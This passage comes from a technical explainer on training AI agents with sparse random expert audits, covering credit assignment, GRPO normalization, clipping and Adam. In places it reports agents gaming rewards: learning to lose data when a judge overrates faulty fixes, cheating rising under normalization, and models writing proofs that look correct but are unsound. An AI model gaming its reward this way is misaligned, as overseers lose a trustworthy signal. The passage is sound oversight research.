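The judge gives the fix that loses data +0.8, and the expert gives it −1. If the trainer fits the judge after the audits, an audited fix gets a score of −1 and no correction, while an unaudited one still gets +0.8, assuming the judge doesn't generalize from the audit. At an audit rate of 1 percent, the average reward is 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.78 instead of −1, because the judge's score f now depends on the coin flip that decides whether the fix is audited.

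One solution is to split the audits, fitting the judge on one half and computing residuals on the other. Pham and colleagues warn that when labels are scarce, halving them noticeably harms both the judge and the model being trained. They preferred a ready-made judge that had never seen their labels.

Cross-fitting makes better use of the audits. The trainer divides all outputs at random into, say, five groups, and scores each group with a judge fitted on the audits from the other four. The trainer can then use each verdict to fit four of the judges and to correct the fifth, which was fitted without it. This requires fitting five judges instead of one.

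When training is ongoing, the order of steps can ensure that the judge is never corrected with audits it was fitted on. The trainer scores today's outputs with a judge fitted on audits up to yesterday, randomly selects outputs to audit, computes the residuals between the verdicts and the judge's scores, and only then adds today's verdicts to the judge's training data. Each verdict is used first to correct the judge's scores and later to train the judge, and regular refitting helps the judge keep up with changes in the model's outputs.

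## Credit assignment: one verdict for many steps

The examples so far treat a bug fix as a single act, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, including reading files, running tests and editing code. If an expert audits the finished task and gives it one score, the trainer has to work out how much credit or blame each step deserves. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

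### How noise grows with the number of steps

The policy gradient handles the problem crudely, by giving every step the same reward, as GRPO does with every token. The probability of a whole task is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its score, ∇ log π, is the sum of the steps' scores. The trainer multiplies that sum by the verdict.

This is right on average, but it adds noise. Each step's score averages to zero given the steps before it, so the cross-terms average to zero and the average squared length of the summed scores equals the sum of the steps' average squared lengths. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* proves that if each step's average squared length is at most C and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance for a task of H steps is at most CH. Auditing at rate p raises this bound to CH/p. With 50 steps and an audit rate of 1 percent, the bound is 5,000 times as high as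 for a single step that the expert always judges.

The same paper measured this growth on two simulated control tasks. When episodes went from 5 steps to 200, the gradient noise scale (the batch size at which noise equals signal) rose from 13 to 533 on the simpler task and from 144 to 4,032 on the harder one. By the earlier variance formula, a trainer who audits only a small fraction of episodes would need about 4,000 audited episodes per batch for signal to equal noise on the harder task at 200 steps.

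Baselines also get worse as tasks get longer. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that GRPO uses one baseline for all the steps of an attempt. An agent whose code passes most tests at step 40 has a much better chance of success than it had at step 1, so a baseline that suits step 1 is too low for step 40.

### A 50-step task with one bad step

Suppose a coding agent takes 50 steps. At each step it chooses between two options with equal probability, and each step has its own parameter. Both options are harmless at every step except step 17, where one option writes users' passwords to a log. The expert gives the task a score of −1 if the agent chose that option and 0 otherwise.

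If we ignore the audit weight, when a task gets −1, the trainer lowers the probability that the agent will repeat each of the 50 choices it made. At a learning rate of 1, each probability falls from 50 to 38 percent, although 49 of the choices did no harm.

Only averaging over many tasks corrects the penalties on harmless choices. Among tasks that get −1, the agent will have chosen each option at a harmless step, such as step 30, about equally often, so the pushes there roughly cancel, while those at step 17 always go the same way. Over 100 audited tasks, the average push at step 17 is 0.25, and the typical leftover push at each harmless step is 0.035. But there are 49 harmless steps, and their leftover pushes have a combined length of about 0.25, so the noise is still about as large as the signal.

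The expert could instead read one random step per task, and the trainer could multiply the verdict by 50 and apply it only to that step. Harmless steps then get no push. If the agent logged passwords, the expert finds the bad step only 2 percent of the time, but the penalty when that happens is −50. The average push at step 17 is again 0.25.

A third option is to read the whole task and give every step its own verdict. The table compares the three at an audit rate of 1 percent, with the batch just large enough for noise to equal signal.

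| What the expert judges | Weight on a verdict | Tasks in the batch | Tasks audited | Steps read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole task, with one verdict | 100 | 9,999 | 100 | 5,000 |
| One random step | 5,000 | 9,999 | 100 | 100 |
| Every step, with a verdict each | 100 | 199 | 2 | 100 |

The first two methods are equally noisy per audited task, but the whole-task verdict spreads its noise over the harmless steps, while the single-step verdict concentrates it in rare, large corrections at step 17. Single-step audits require a fiftieth of the reading if the expert can judge a step without reading the others. If understanding each step takes ten steps' worth of reading, the figure in the second row rises to 1,000, and reading whole tasks and marking every step becomes the better choice. In practice, two audited tasks would be far too few, because real tasks can go wrong in different ways.

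### When step audits give the same average

Auditing one random step matches auditing the whole task on average if the task's value is the sum of its step values, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₀, and the expert can judge each step in context. The audited step's value multiplied by 50 then equals exactly R when averaged over the random choice of step.

The trainer also has to credit the right steps. Suppose the agent deletes a backup at step 5, and at step 30 a database migration fails and destroys the only remaining copy. If the expert penalizes step 30 and the trainer applies the penalty only there, the agent learns to avoid migrations but keeps deleting backups. The trainer can instead apply each verdict to the audited step and every step before it. Later steps can't have affected the verdict, so leaving them out reduces noise without changing the average training update.

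The other remedy is for the expert to judge how much a step changed the expected reward for the whole task, which puts the penalty on step 5. This change is the step's advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage under any policy can serve as an optimal step reward. Rewarding a step by the expected total reward after it, without subtracting the expected total before it, can lead to a worse policy. To estimate the advantage, the expert has to predict what the agent will do next, which is harder than spotting a mistake.

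*MONA* (2025) uses forward-looking judgments for a different purpose, which is to avoid reinforcing a multi-step scheme merely because it ends in a high reward. Its agent learns only from the reward for its next action, which reflects how promising the overseer thinks the action is. Later results never affect the training signal for earlier steps. The agent therefore no longer learns to maximize the whole-task verdict, so a trainer who chooses this method gives up the equality on purpose.

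### Harm that no single step contains

Some tasks have value only if every step is correct. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99 percent of the time. The expected sum of step scores is 99 out of 100, but the chance that all the steps are correct is only 37 percent. An agent that maximizes the sum can therefore produce proofs that are invalid even though almost every step is correct.

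Harm can also arise from a combination of acceptable steps. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 computer tasks of this kind. In one, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each page is harmless on its own. General-purpose open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs, though the proprietary models tested did so in at most 3.6 percent.

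Annotators who saw one page at a time flagged 2 of 144 pages from the harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from harmless versions. In another test, two annotators considered whole tasks and never chose to carry out a harmful one as asked. An expert who audits single pages would therefore score almost every step 0, and multiplying those scores by 50 would leave them at 0. The expert could catch the error at the final confirmation, but only by looking up both pages.

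A fault can also span separate outputs. Suppose an agent adds a page that lists customer records without a password, which is acceptable because only the office network can reach it. A week later, the agent opens that network to the internet so that staff can work from home. If experts audit each output independently at a rate of 1 percent, they will examine both changes in one case in 10,000. If the trainer samples whole projects at random at the same rate, the experts will see both changes in 1 percent of cases and the weight will be 100 instead of 10,000, but they will have to read the whole project.

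### Feedback on work too long to read

Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to train a model when people can't judge a whole output. They assume that feedback is reliable only up to a certain length and that the work divides into pieces. For an essay, a high-level policy chooses the arguments and a low-level policy writes each one out. A 50-step task might consist of ten five-step pieces, with reliable feedback on at most ten steps at a time.

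If people can give numerical scores, feedback on the pieces is enough. Yan and Lipton prove that the shortfall of the whole is at most about the sum of the shortfalls of the pieces, so errors don't multiply. The proof requires the values of the pieces to add up and each piece to have a goal that the policy can reach, such as a paragraph that completes the planned argument. The score must include a bonus for reaching that goal. If each step earns at most 1, the bonus must be at least twice the number of steps in the whole task. Without the bonus, a policy could write an elegant paragraph that leaves the next one nothing to build on. In a step audit, the expert therefore has to check both the quality of a piece and the state in which it leaves the work.

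The trainer needs people to compare whole plans as well as pieces of the output. Knowing which of two versions of an argument is better doesn't tell the trainer whether the essay should have made a different argument. Yan and Lipton prove that if the trainer collects only comparisons of pieces, some error can remain no matter how many it collects. To compare plans, people can imagine how the current model would carry them out, which is hard, or imagine them carried out perfectly, which is easier but biases the answers.

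The paper has no experiments. In its method, people score every piece the agent produces rather than a random sample. The goals also limit how good the result can be. If the outline calls for poor arguments, the agent learns to write those arguments well.

### Experiments with step-level rewards

In an early comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained some reward models for mathematics on labels for each step and others on a single label for the whole solution, then used each model to choose from 500 solutions per problem. The models trained on step labels chose better at every amount of training data tested.

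*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for agents, because it separates the amount of feedback from where the credit goes. In one example, an agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two others. One attempt only reads the list of alarms, and another makes two of the three changes. Both fail, so a reward based only on the final verdict is the same for each. Ma and colleagues rerun the task's automated checks after every turn and reward any increase in the share that pass.

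Models of three sizes were trained on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and tested on 168 others. For any given attempt, the second and third methods in the table give the same total score, but only the third also credits progress to the turn that made it and the turns leading up to it.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
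| Progress added to the attempt's score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Progress also credited to turns | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Each figure is the average of three runs. Progress information had little effect when every turn shared it, but it raised success by 2 to 6 points when the trainer credited it to individual turns. The gain was smallest for the largest model, which failed less often and so had less to learn from partial progress.

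*AttnSR* (2026) also found that where step rewards are placed matters. It uses the model's attention patterns to estimate which steps contributed to the final response. On the ScienceWorld benchmark, the method improved results at every checkpoint with 29.9 percent fewer interactions.

A more detailed reward can help even when every step receives the same one. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics. It solved 63.7 percent of problems when the reward for the whole answer was the share of correct steps, compared with 53.8 percent when only the final answer counted. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22 percent of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40 percent for the model rewarded only for final answers. The step-rewarded model had learned to write many correct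 calculations that didn't always form an argument, which is a danger of adding up step scores.

None of these agent experiments paid experts to judge steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes nearly all the step-level supervision work it covers as an attempt to do without human step labels. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), notes that researchers have tested credit assignment methods on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more.

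### Spending a fixed audit budget

How much a team should pay for step verdicts depends on what a final verdict reveals about early steps. In Emadi's model, each later step preserves only a fraction η of the evidence about an earlier one. With n verdicts on final results, the trainer can assess steps up to about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end, where Δ² measures how distinguishable a good and a bad version of the step are at first. With η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, values from one of Emadi's examples, 10,000 verdicts reach back 47 steps. A hundred verdicts, a more realistic number for experts, reach back only 18. If η is the same at every step, evenly spaced checks make the hardest step as easy as possible to assess.

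Jia and colleagues are more optimistic about final verdicts. They prove that if the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and the data cover the relevant situations well, learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. That factor may still be too large in practice, since the number of verdicts in their guarantee grows with the cube of the number of steps. Emadi's setting violates the coverage condition. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also constructs two-step problems in which an agent that explores for itself needs exponentially more samples if it sees only totals.

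A critic can recover some step-level credit without extra expert labels. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, agents worked at the command line. PPO, which has a critic, matched GRPO with 128 attempts per update instead of 512. Over 200 updates, that is 25,600 attempts instead of 102,400, although pretraining the critic took up to 16,000 more. PPO's advantage disappeared at 2,048 attempts per update, so a critic is most useful when verdicts are scarce. This critic also saw the grading tests and the target state, which would not exist for most work that needs an expert.

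Step-level estimates can be noisy too, because the result that follows a step also depends on later actions. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a step's own estimate less weight when later randomness accounts for most of the variation. The paper reports consistent gains with three models on three benchmarks.

Choosing which steps to label can save more. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trained a model to judge individual steps, labelling only the examples it was most uncertain about. The model scored 75.0 percent on ProcessBench, a test of such judges, at an estimated 6 percent of the usual labelling cost, though a strong reasoning model supplied the labels. A judge like this could score every step while random audits correct it, as long as even the steps it scores with high confidence have some chance of an audit.

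An expert who has to read most of a task anyway wastes much of that work by returning a single number. The expert can instead give a verdict on each step and put any harm that belongs to no single step into a remainder, so that the step verdicts and the remainder add up to the whole-task verdict. The trainer applies each step verdict to that step and the ones before it, and the remainder to all 50 steps. For the hot tub booking, every step gets 0 and the remainder is −1. The average gradient is the same as with a whole-task verdict, but harmless steps after a mistake are no longer penalized for it.

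## Where real training procedures depart from the proof

The proof assumes that the model update is linear in the reward, as it is in plain REINFORCE. Most programs that train language models, however, rescale rewards, cap large numbers, adjust the step size for each parameter and reuse old outputs. These measures help keep training stable when every output has a reward of ordinary size, but they cause trouble when rewards are zero 99 percent of the time and a hundred times their normal size otherwise.

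### Dividing by the group's spread

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt, and the expert audits one of them and gives it a verdict of r. The recorded rewards are r/p and seven zeros. Their mean is r/(8p) and their standard deviation is √7 × |r|/(8p), so the audited answer's advantage is

(r/p − r/(8p)) / (√7 × |r|/(8p)) = ±√7, or about ±2.65

The audited answer's advantage has the same sign as r, but the size of the verdict and the weight 1/p both cancel. Each of the seven unaudited answers gets an advantage of magnitude 1/√7, or about 0.38, with the opposite sign.

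| Verdict | Audit rate | Recorded reward | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the spread | Each unaudited answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 87.5 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 8.75 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| −0.1 | 1% | −10 | −8.75 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| −1 | 1% | −100 | −87.5 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

At an audit rate of 1 percent, only 7.7 percent of groups contain an audit, and more than 96 percent of those groups contain exactly one. The table therefore covers almost every update that uses a verdict.

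The division does little damage if all outputs have the same audit rate and every verdict is 1 or −1. The sign then contains all the information in the verdict, the pushes on unaudited answers cancel over many groups, and the lost weight only changes the effective learning rate.

When GRPO reduces each verdict to its sign, it can favour the wrong behaviour if verdicts vary in size. Suppose 80 percent of patches earn 0.1 and the rest have a security hole and earn −1, for an average of −0.12. Rewrites earn 0.1 70 percent of the time and −0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.04, so training should favour them. But the signs average 0.6 for patches and 0.4 for rewrites, so GRPO favours patches.

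Unequal audit rates cause the same kind of error because GRPO removes the weights that corrected for them in the earlier example of patches and rewrites.

The effect is most serious when audits correct a cheap judge. Suppose one fix in each group of eight loses data. The judge gives it 0.8 and gives the other seven 0.5. The expert would give the faulty fix −1 and agrees with the judge about the rest. With an audit rate of 1 percent, the faulty fix has a doubly robust reward of 0.8 if unaudited and −179.2 if audited, which averages to the correct −1. After division by the group's standard deviation, its advantage is +2.65 if unaudited and −2.65 if audited. The average is 0.99 × 2.65 − 0.01 × 2.65, or about +2.59, so the agent learns to lose data almost as fast as it would with no audits. Without the division, the average advantage would be −1.31. A milder version of this effect may explain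 why cheating rose from 0.8 percent to 19 percent when Li and colleagues added the division to their weighted corrections.

Division also inflates small rewards. If a trainer adds a bonus of 0.01 for fixes with a short description, and only one fix in an unaudited group earns it, that fix gets an advantage of +2.65, the same advantage as a fix the expert has found sound. Since 92 percent of groups have no audit, the bonus could easily dominate training.

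*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports this kind of inflation in simulated household tasks. The agent earned 10 for completing a task, plus a small reward for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward supplied most of the spread in rewards. Wang varied its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, but the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1 percent or less. The agents had settled into behaviour that made their surroundings easy to predict. Removing only the division restored the success rate to its level without the prediction reward. The experiment tested small, frequent rewards rather than large, rare ones, but the same cancellation occurs with both.

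Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that, in groups of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. If the expert audits one answer, that answer gets an advantage of +1 or −1 and the other gets the opposite. The update therefore gives an answer nobody has read as much weight as the one the expert judged.

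### Group-relative bias and discarded groups

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which changes the goal of training even when every answer is graded. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that with pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √ρ instead of the pass rate ρ. The slope of this function is 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), so a gain of one percentage point counts about 1.7 times as much on a prompt with a pass rate of 10 or 90 percent as on one at 50 percent.

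Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a group of any size G. They show that subtracting the group mean is the same as subtracting the average of the other answers (a leave-one-out baseline) and multiplying by (G − 1)/G. The learning rate can absorb this constant, so only dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the training objective. For 215,608 mathematics problems with measured pass rates, they calculate that this division raises the easiest and hardest problems' share of the training signal from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

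Sparse audits mostly remove this bias. A group of eight answers rarely contains more than one audited pass, and a single audited pass gets a normalized advantage of 2.65 whether the model usually solves the problem or usually fails.

A second bias appears when trainers keep only groups with unequal rewards. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that on hard prompts the remaining groups have too high a pass rate on average. The group mean used as the baseline is therefore too high, so right answers get too little credit. On easy prompts, wrong answers get too small a penalty. Dividing by the spread of the rewards doesn't remove the error. The mean-centred advantage is still unbiased when averaged over all groups, including those with equal rewards.

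With sparse audits, every prompt looks extremely hard by this measure, because at most 1 percent of answers have a positive recorded reward. Suppose half the answers to a prompt have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The correct baseline is 0.5, but a group with one audited pass has a mean of 12.5, so the advantage of the audited pass is 87.5 instead of 99.5. The shortfall is nearly the same for prompts of any difficulty, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

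The waste from discarding groups is a bigger problem. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups whose answers all get the same reward and samples more until the batch is full. Bay and Yearick estimate that, at a group size of eight, this wastes 44 percent of groups on their mathematics problems. With an audit rate of 1 percent, it wastes at least 92 percent, so a batch of 100 usable groups takes about 1,300 groups, or over 10,000 answers. If failures score 0, DAPO also discards any group whose only audited answer failed, which wastes the expert's work on that answer. Scoring failures as −1 avoids this.

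Some trainers go further and select groups by how much their rewards vary. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for this. When all the answers to a prompt earn similar rewards, the rewards contribute only a weak gradient. The terms that trainers add to keep a model varied and close to its starting point are equally strong on every prompt, so they dominate the update on such prompts. The model then drifts towards stock reasoning that ignores the question. Keeping only the prompts with the most reward variance improved results in planning, mathematics and web navigation.

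With sparse audits, this filter would select for large weights. Suppose 50 groups each contain one audited patch with a weight of 100, and 500 groups each contain one audited rewrite with a weight of 10. All verdicts are 1 or −1. The reward variance is 1,250 in each patch group and 12.5 in each rewrite group. A filter set to keep 90 percent of the total variance would keep the 50 patch groups and discard all 500 verdicts on rewrites.

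### Caps on rewards, gradients and probability ratios

Many programs cap rewards at a fixed size so that a single outlier can't destabilize training. Suppose the cap is 10 and the audit rate is 1 percent. An untidy variable name worth −0.1 has a weighted penalty of −0.1 / 0.01 = −10, which is within the cap. A security hole worth −1 has a weighted penalty of −100, which the cap reduces to −10. Both errors therefore have the same expected penalty, 0.01 × −10 = −0.1, even though the security hole is ten times as serious.

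The cap can make the worse kind of fix look better. If every patch has a minor error worth −0.1, the recorded rewards for patches correctly average −0.1. If half of all rewrites have an error worth −1 and the rest have none, rewrites should average −0.5, but with the cap they average −0.05. The cap leaves the signal intact only if it is at least the largest possible verdict divided by the lowest audit rate, which is 100 here. A trainer who finds such rewards too large can instead lower the learning rate, which reduces the effect of every reward in proportion.

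If the gradient for a whole batch is longer than a set limit, gradient-norm clipping shrinks it to that limit without changing its direction. Suppose a batch contains an audited patch that contributes a gradient of length 100 and an audited rewrite that contributes one of length 10 in an unrelated direction. Their combined length is about 100.5, so a limit of 10 shrinks both about tenfold, leaving 9.95 from the patch and 1 from the rewrite. If the patch hadn't been selected for an audit, the rewrite would have kept its full 10. When audits are so rare that most batches contain at most one, clipping removes nine tenths of the influence of verdicts on patches and usually leaves verdicts on rewrites unchanged.

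PPO clips probability ratios instead of rewards. On the first update from a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and a heavily weighted verdict can change an answer's probability a lot. On later updates, once an answer has become more than 20 percent more likely, clipping prevents its verdict from raising the probability further. Suppose PPO makes four updates per batch, and each update raises an answer's probability by 5 percent if its verdict has a weight of 10 and by 50 percent if the weight is 100. After four updates, the first answer is about 22 percent more likely. The second becomes 50 percent more likely on the first update and then stays there, so ten times the weight produces little more than twice the increase.

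Normalization can trigger this clipping. In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve math problems with shorter reasoning. A strict length limit left many groups of 16 answers with only one rewarded answer. Dividing by the group's spread gave such answers advantages of up to 3.75. These large advantages quickly pushed the answers' ratios out of the band, and clipping then discarded much of the signal. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch halved the largest advantage to 1.88. Partway through training, accuracy on a competition test fell below 5 percent with the group's spread but stayed above 10 percent with the batch's.

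Ratio clipping may matter less in the long run. Gao and colleagues simulated training with up to eight rounds of updates per batch and found that clipping barely changed where the policy settled. Once the policy settles, the ratios stay at 1 and nothing is clipped. However, their simulations had a reward for every answer, and rare rewards with large weights would keep pushing the policy away from where it settled.

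### Adam's step sizes

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that sets a separate step size for each parameter. It keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients, m, and of their squares, v. Each update moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v.

If a parameter has a steady gradient g, then m is g and √v is |g|, so the parameter moves one full step each time. If the gradient is instead g/p with probability p and zero otherwise, the average is still g, but the average square is p × (g/p)² = g²/p, so √v is |g|/√p. The parameter then moves only √p as far, or a tenth of a step at an audit rate of 1 percent. Multiplying every reward by the same constant doesn't change this, because the constant cancels in m/√v.

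This calculation assumes that each update uses one output. If each update averages over n outputs with the same true gradient, the distance becomes

1 / √(1 + (1 − p)/(np))

At an audit rate of 1 percent, this is 0.71 of a full step with 100 outputs per update, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.995 with 10,000. The distortion therefore depends on the expected number of audits per update, np, and largely disappears once np reaches ten.

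The count of audits must include only those relevant to the parameter in question. Suppose a cheap judge catches one kind of fault every time, but only audits reveal a second kind that is just as serious. If different parameters control the two faults and audits of the second kind are rare, the agent unlearns the second fault up to ten times more slowly than the first.

A worse failure is possible when frequent small gradients and rare large ones act on the same parameter. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives an example in which the gradient is 1,010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. The average is 10.1 − 9.9 = 0.2, so the parameter should move in the direction set by the rare gradient. Adam instead moved it to the worst point in its permitted range. The example closely resembles training in which a judge slightly overrates a fault on every output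 and an occasional weighted audit corrects it.

A version with the large gradient at regular intervals, once every 101 steps, shows why. The large gradient immediately inflates v, which shrinks the step it produces. As v decays, the small gradients produce larger steps in the other direction. With the settings that Reddi and colleagues used, and ignoring the averaging in m, each large gradient moves the parameter by about 8 times the learning rate, and the 100 small ones that follow move it back by about 10 times the learning rate. In spot-checking, an audit can likewise slow down the updates that follow it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also notes that past large gradients can suppress Adam's later updates.

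Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that divides by the square root of the largest v so far. Once that maximum stops rising, the step size no longer depends on recent gradients, and each parameter's update is linear again. In their example, AMSGrad reached the right answer.

How much this matters for ordinary training is still disputed. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) proves that for every setting of Adam's two averaging rates there is a problem on which it fails, even if all gradients are between 1 and 3 in size. In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) respond to the earlier counterexample by pointing out that practitioners choose the settings after they know the problem. They prove that for a fixed problem, Adam gets close to a solution if v, its running average of squared gradients, has a long enough memory,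 and that smaller batches need a longer one.

Sparse audits act like a smaller batch, so the usual optimizer settings may be a poor choice. Developers of large language models commonly set the decay rate for v, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, to 0.95. If relevant audits arrive about once every 100 updates, a squared gradient from one audit keeps only 0.6 percent of its initial influence on v by the time of the next. With a decay rate of 0.999, it would keep 90 percent.

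### Verdicts that arrive after the model has changed

An earlier example showed that late verdicts can push training in the wrong direction and that a probability ratio can correct this, but the correction becomes impractical for long outputs. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so if each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 percent more likely, the answer's ratio is about 21,000. Multiplying that by an audit weight of 100 gives a single verdict a weight of over two million.

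PPO and GRPO instead use a separate ratio for each token and clip it, which keeps the ratios small but leaves some of the bias. Clipping also discards some late verdicts. If a token in an approved answer has become more than 20 percent more likely since the answer was sampled, the approval no longer affects that token, but a penalty would still count in full and be multiplied by the larger ratio.

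Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how delay limits the learning rate. They trained models with one and three billion parameters on answers from an older copy of the model, which they replaced after every S updates. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so doubling S roughly halved it. This is consistent with their theory, in which the bias from old data is at most proportional to the delay times the learning rate.

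In runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate may only postpone collapse. A period of rising rewards is therefore weak evidence that a delay is safe.

Expert verdicts could arrive much later than any feedback in these experiments. If a model makes 1,000 updates in the week an expert needs for a verdict, the rule implies a learning rate 100 times lower than for a delay of ten updates. That extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Song and colleagues also delayed whole batches, whereas a trainer with a good judge would delay only the corrections. The safest alternative is to stop updating until the verdicts arrive, but that leaves the model idle for a week.

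### Why trainers normalize anyway

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the spread of a prompt's rewards acts as an adaptive step size. The safe step size depends on the curvature of expected reward, meaning how quickly its slope changes. They prove that for pass/fail rewards and a simplified policy, the curvature for each prompt is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. Dividing by the spread therefore takes larger steps where the slope is steady and smaller ones where it changes quickly. If gradients for different prompts don't interfere, this gives a better guarantee on the speed of training whenever the average spread is below 0.4.

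Their experiments support a limited version of this claim. At 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by each prompt's spread did better than using one spread for all prompts or not dividing at all. At 7 billion parameters, they found no statistically significant difference.

The argument doesn't carry over to sparse audits, because the recorded spread doesn't measure the true one. Suppose verdicts are pass/fail and half of the answers to a prompt pass, so the true spread is 0.5. At an audit rate of 1 percent, the recorded spread in a group of eight is 0 about 96 percent of the time and 33 in nearly all other cases. A trainer who wants adaptive steps could instead estimate the spread from a cheap judge's scores or from past verdicts on similar prompts. As long as the trainer fixes the estimate before randomly choosing which answers to audit, dividing by it doesn't cancel the audit weight.

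Dropping the division can also cause trouble when there are several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model had one reward for calling software tools correctly and another for using the right format. Dropping the division lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 30.2 to 29.3 percent, but reduced the share of outputs in the right format from 76 percent to zero. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them worked best, with 32.8 percent accuracy and 81 percent correct format. This would not solve the problem for audits, because the weight would still cancel within the audit reward.

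*HPO* (2026) also removes the division, but finds that giving failures their full weight can hinder training when successes are rare, so it multiplies negative advantages by a factor between 0 and 1. With audits, a factor of 0.5 would halve the penalty for a security hole relative to the reward for a sound fix, which defeats the purpose of looking for holes.

### Procedures closer to the proof

A trainer can keep GRPO's division by choosing at random, with probability p, whether the expert judges all eight answers in a group or none. For each judged group, the program computes the advantages from the unweighted verdicts, then multiplies them by 1/p. Since the advantages don't depend on the random choice, the average is p × A/p = A, where A is the advantage GRPO would give if the expert judged everything. The 2 arcsin √ρ distortion remains, but sparse auditing adds no further bias.

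The drawback is narrower coverage, because 100 audits cover about 12 prompts instead of nearly 100. If one prompt in 100 involves payment code, the chance of auditing no such prompt rises from about 37 to 88 percent.

The other approach is to audit answers independently and remove the division. A leave-one-out baseline then keeps the gradient unbiased, but it performs poorly if the trainer computes it from the recorded rewards. With pass/fail verdicts, a pass rate of 50 percent and an audit rate of 1 percent, the average squared advantage is about 57 with this baseline and 50 with none. The baseline adds noise because it averages seven rewards that are nearly always 0 and occasionally 100. Subtracting a fixed 0.5 from each verdict before weighting it, as described earlier, lowers the average squared advantage to 25.

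Whole-group audits make leave-one-out baselines useful again, because every other answer in the group has a real verdict. In the earlier example, where pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the corresponding figure is about 18, close to the 16 of a perfect baseline. Auditing by group therefore improves comparisons between answers to the same prompt but covers fewer prompts.

Dividing by the spread of the whole batch, as Bian and colleagues did, preserves the relative weights of verdicts within a batch but not between batches. A batch with four times as many audits has about twice the spread, so each verdict in it counts half as much. This matters less with larger batches, because the number of audits in each is more predictable.

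Accumulating audits before each update helps with Adam and usually makes gradient clipping less severe. It can't help with GRPO's division, because that happens separately in each group. At an audit rate of 1 percent, 100 audits per update require 10,000 outputs and, if each audit takes an hour, 100 hours of expert time. A project with 1,000 expert hours could make only ten updates. Accumulation also has no general guarantee of working with Adam. *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of ADAM* (2022) constructs problems on which Adam fails for every batch size smaller than the full dataset.

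Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) removes the problem, because SGD moves each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient. Researchers have long considered SGD a bad choice for language models, but *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that it works well for reinforcement learning with automated checks. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with answers limited to the length used in training. AdamW is the version of Adam most commonly used for language models.

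| Model | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.2 | 29.4 |

With longer answers, SGD did better on two of the three models and worse on the third. It also used 15.7 gigabytes less memory on the smallest model, but it needed a much larger learning rate. These runs had a reward for every answer and kept GRPO's division, so the gradients were never as uneven as those from sparse audits. With a weight of 100, SGD would pass the full jump on to the parameters, and the trainer would have to lower the learning rate or collect more audits per update to control it.

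## Errors in the verdicts: random noise and systematic mistakes

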